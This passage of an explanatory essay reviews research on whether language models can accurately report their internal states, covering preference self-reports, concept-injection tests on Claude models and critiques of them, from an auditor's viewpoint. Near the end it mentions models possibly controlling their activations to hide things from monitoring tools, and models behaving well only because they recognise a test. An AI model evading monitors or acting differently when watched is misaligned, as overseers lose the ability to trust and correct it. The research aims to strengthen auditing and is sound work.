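This is stronger evidence that the explanations are accurate, because the correct answers came from rerunning the model and not from another tool's labels. The 25-point gap on hints is also hard to attribute to training alone, since both explainers were trained. But the comparison didn't include a close relative of Qwen3-8B, so similarity could again be responsible. Similarity could also explain why, in the study by Mayne and colleagues, models' own explanations helped observers predict their behavior slightly better than outsiders' explanations did.

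For someone who wants to understand Llama-3.1-8B, it doesn't matter whether the best explainer is the model itself or a close relative. Li and colleagues emphasise that self-explanation also needs less training data. With 0.8% of the data, Llama-3.1-8B reached 89% of its final score on full activations, but that is about 44 points, hardly more than the 43.3 it scored without training when the researchers picked the best of five attempts. The data efficiency was more impressive on the features themselves, where the untrained model scored much lower.

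### Information that drives choices but not reports

A model's self-report can fail even when the model clearly contains the relevant information. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained language models to make choices for 100 fictional characters. One character might care a lot about the noise of a washing machine and little about its price. They set these preferences at random and never stated them, so a model had to learn them from examples of the character's choices.

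They then asked the model, in a separate conversation, how much weight the character gave to each attribute. Because the weights were random, the model couldn't work them out from common sense. The researchers measured faithfulness as the correlation between the weights the model reported and those implied by its choices.

| Stage of training (Qwen3-32B) | Match between choices and intended preferences | Match between choices and self-report |
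|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At step 1,000, the preferences already guided the model's choices, but its reports hardly reflected them. By step 3,000, the reports were fairly accurate, although nobody had trained the model to give them. Atkinson and colleagues looked for the cause by removing what the model had learned, a few layers at a time. They found that the preferences were stored five or six layers earlier in the network at step 3,000 than at step 1,000. They suggest that the parts of the network that put information into words could use the preferences only after this shift.

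A second experiment fits this account. A smaller model, Qwen3-14B, couldn't report its preferences when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, its reports became markedly better. The information had to go into the earlier layers because the later ones couldn't change.

The researchers also tested whether they could tell if a model's reports were accurate without reading them. They measured which parts of each model contributed to its choices and which contributed to its reports, and calculated how similar the two patterns were. The average similarity was 0.34 for 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 for 32 with inaccurate ones. This method could help where nobody can check a report directly. So far it applies to simple preferences that the researchers planted, and models may store real goals less neatly.

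An outsider can also infer these preferences by watching enough choices, which is how the researchers measured them. An accurate self-report would give an auditor the same information in one answer, which could be useful even though the report fails a strict test of privileged access.

### Injected concepts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested introspection in the company's Claude models by changing a model's internal activity and asking whether it detected the change. To find the pattern of activity for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activity when it was asked about that word and subtracted its average activity when it was asked about other words. Lindsey then "injected" the concept by adding this pattern to the model's activity during another conversation.

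The model was told in its prompt that a researcher might inject thoughts, and was asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model identified the concept and reported an injected thought before mentioning that concept. If it mentioned the concept first, it could have read the concept off its own output.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the concept at the best strength, about two-thirds of the way through the network. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injections also didn't make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward "yes" doesn't explain its successes.

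Lindsey sets four requirements for a model's report about its own state to count as introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. The state must influence the report internally, so that the model isn't inferring its state from its own output. Finally, before reporting the state, the model must represent the fact that it is in that state, as well as being in it. Lindsey's experiments provide good evidence for the first three requirements in the successful trials, but only indirect evidence for the fourth, as the paper acknowledges.

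Suppose an auditor runs 200 trials and injects a concept in half of them. At Opus 4.1's rates, the model would correctly report 20 injections and miss or misidentify the other 80. If it answered "no" in all of those 80 and in the 100 trials without an injection, 44% of its "no" answers would be wrong. The auditor could treat a "yes" as strong evidence of an injection but would learn very little from a "no".

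The model also did much better when it was warned about injections. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested introspection. Even in successful trials, the model added details nobody could check, such as that a thought felt artificially placed. Lindsey warns that it may have made these up.

### Two conditions for introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that experiments like these haven't established introspection in the strong sense. They say the task must require privileged access, so that nobody could solve it from the input alone. It must also require second-order computation, meaning that the model has to represent something about its own internal state, such as "my answer was a guess". Using an internal state isn't enough, because a language model uses its internal states for everything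 it does.

Singh and colleagues first challenged a study by Ji-An and co-authors in which models predicted labels derived from their own activity. The material included sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" and the same sentence with "hated" in place of "loved". A model could sort these by whether the action was wrong, without examining its own activity. Singh and colleagues removed this shortcut by assigning the moral labels at random before deriving the labels the models had to predict. The models' accuracy fell close to what they would have got by always choosing the more common label.

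They also trained simple classifiers on the input words alone, and these predicted another set of the study's labels at least as well as the models did. In a related study, models predicted how strongly they held a belief when the prompt contradicted it, for example by claiming that Rome is the capital of France. Classifiers given only the two names, "France" and "Rome", again did at least as well.

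Lindsey's experiment meets the condition of privileged access, because nothing in the text reveals the injection. Singh and colleagues object that the model may only be detecting that something is unusual. They tested this with a "gaslight" prompt that told the model it was obsessed with a concept, which made the situation unusual without an injection.

They couldn't test the Claude models, so they used open ones. When the only possible answers were "injection" and "nothing", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's result but also classified many gaslight trials as injections, which is understandable because neither answer was right for those trials. A more informative test added a third answer, for manipulation through the prompt. Llama-3.1-70B then did little better than chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen-3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B,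 which had also largely reproduced Lindsey's result, failed this test too.

A general sense that something is odd doesn't fully explain Lindsey's results, because a successful model also had to name the concept. But naming it might not require introspection, because an injected concept makes a model more likely to talk about that concept. One process could detect the oddity while another supplied the word. Lindsey also found that models could repeat a sentence accurately while separately reporting a concept injected over it, so the Claude models don't simply confuse injected concepts with text. But Lindsey didn't ask them in that experiment where an odd influence had come from, the question the open models got wrong.

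Singh and colleagues don't conclude that models can't introspect. They think researchers could probably train models to tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. But even that ability wouldn't satisfy their second condition. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a certain internal number got too high. The message would be correct for a simple causal reason, without the program representing its own state in the sense they require.

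Aoki and colleagues tested whether models can control their internal states, not just report them. Four models repeated a fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score, without knowing what the score measured. A classifier computed it from the model's internal activity. Some comparisons showed small effects, but they weren't consistent across models and datasets. If models could reliably control their internal activity, they might be able to hide things from tools that monitor it.

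### Does a useful report need introspection?

The program that prints a warning when a number gets too high would be useful to an engineer, whether or not anyone calls it introspective. The same applies to a model that predicts how it would behave by, in effect, running through the question again. Singh and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation for an earlier finding that models could learn to predict their own behaviour. Someone who needs to know what the model will do can use the prediction even if the model has no representation of its own state.

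High average accuracy isn't enough to make explanations useful. Suppose a lender's model refuses 1,000 applicants, 950 because of missed payments and 50 because of their postcode. A language model that always gives missed payments as the reason is right 95% of the time, but it never identifies a postcode refusal. Another language model gives the true cause for 90% of each group, which makes it less accurate overall, but it identifies 45 of the 50 postcode refusals. It also wrongly attributes 95 other refusals to the postcode, so an auditor would have 140 cases to check by changing the postcode and rerunning the lender's model. The second language model is much more useful to the auditor because its explanations change when the cause changes.

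This is close to Lindsey's requirement that a report depend on the state it describes. It matters less when people can check an explanation in another way, as a doctor can check medical evidence. Li and colleagues want people to validate self-descriptions with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. But if an auditor asks whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test, the auditor may have no simple way to confirm the answer. The auditor then needs evidence from other cases that such reports depend on the facts.

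An auditor might want a model to warn them when somebody has tampered with its internal activity. If the model gives the same warning whenever a prompt is strange, the auditor will investigate many harmless conversations. The auditor can check for this by testing the model on strange prompts as well as on real tampering, without deciding what counts as introspection. Privileged access is useful when the information is unavailable from the inputs and outputs, because then an outside observer can't supply the same explanation. Second-order representation matters to the auditor only if it makes the model's reports more reliable in untested cases.
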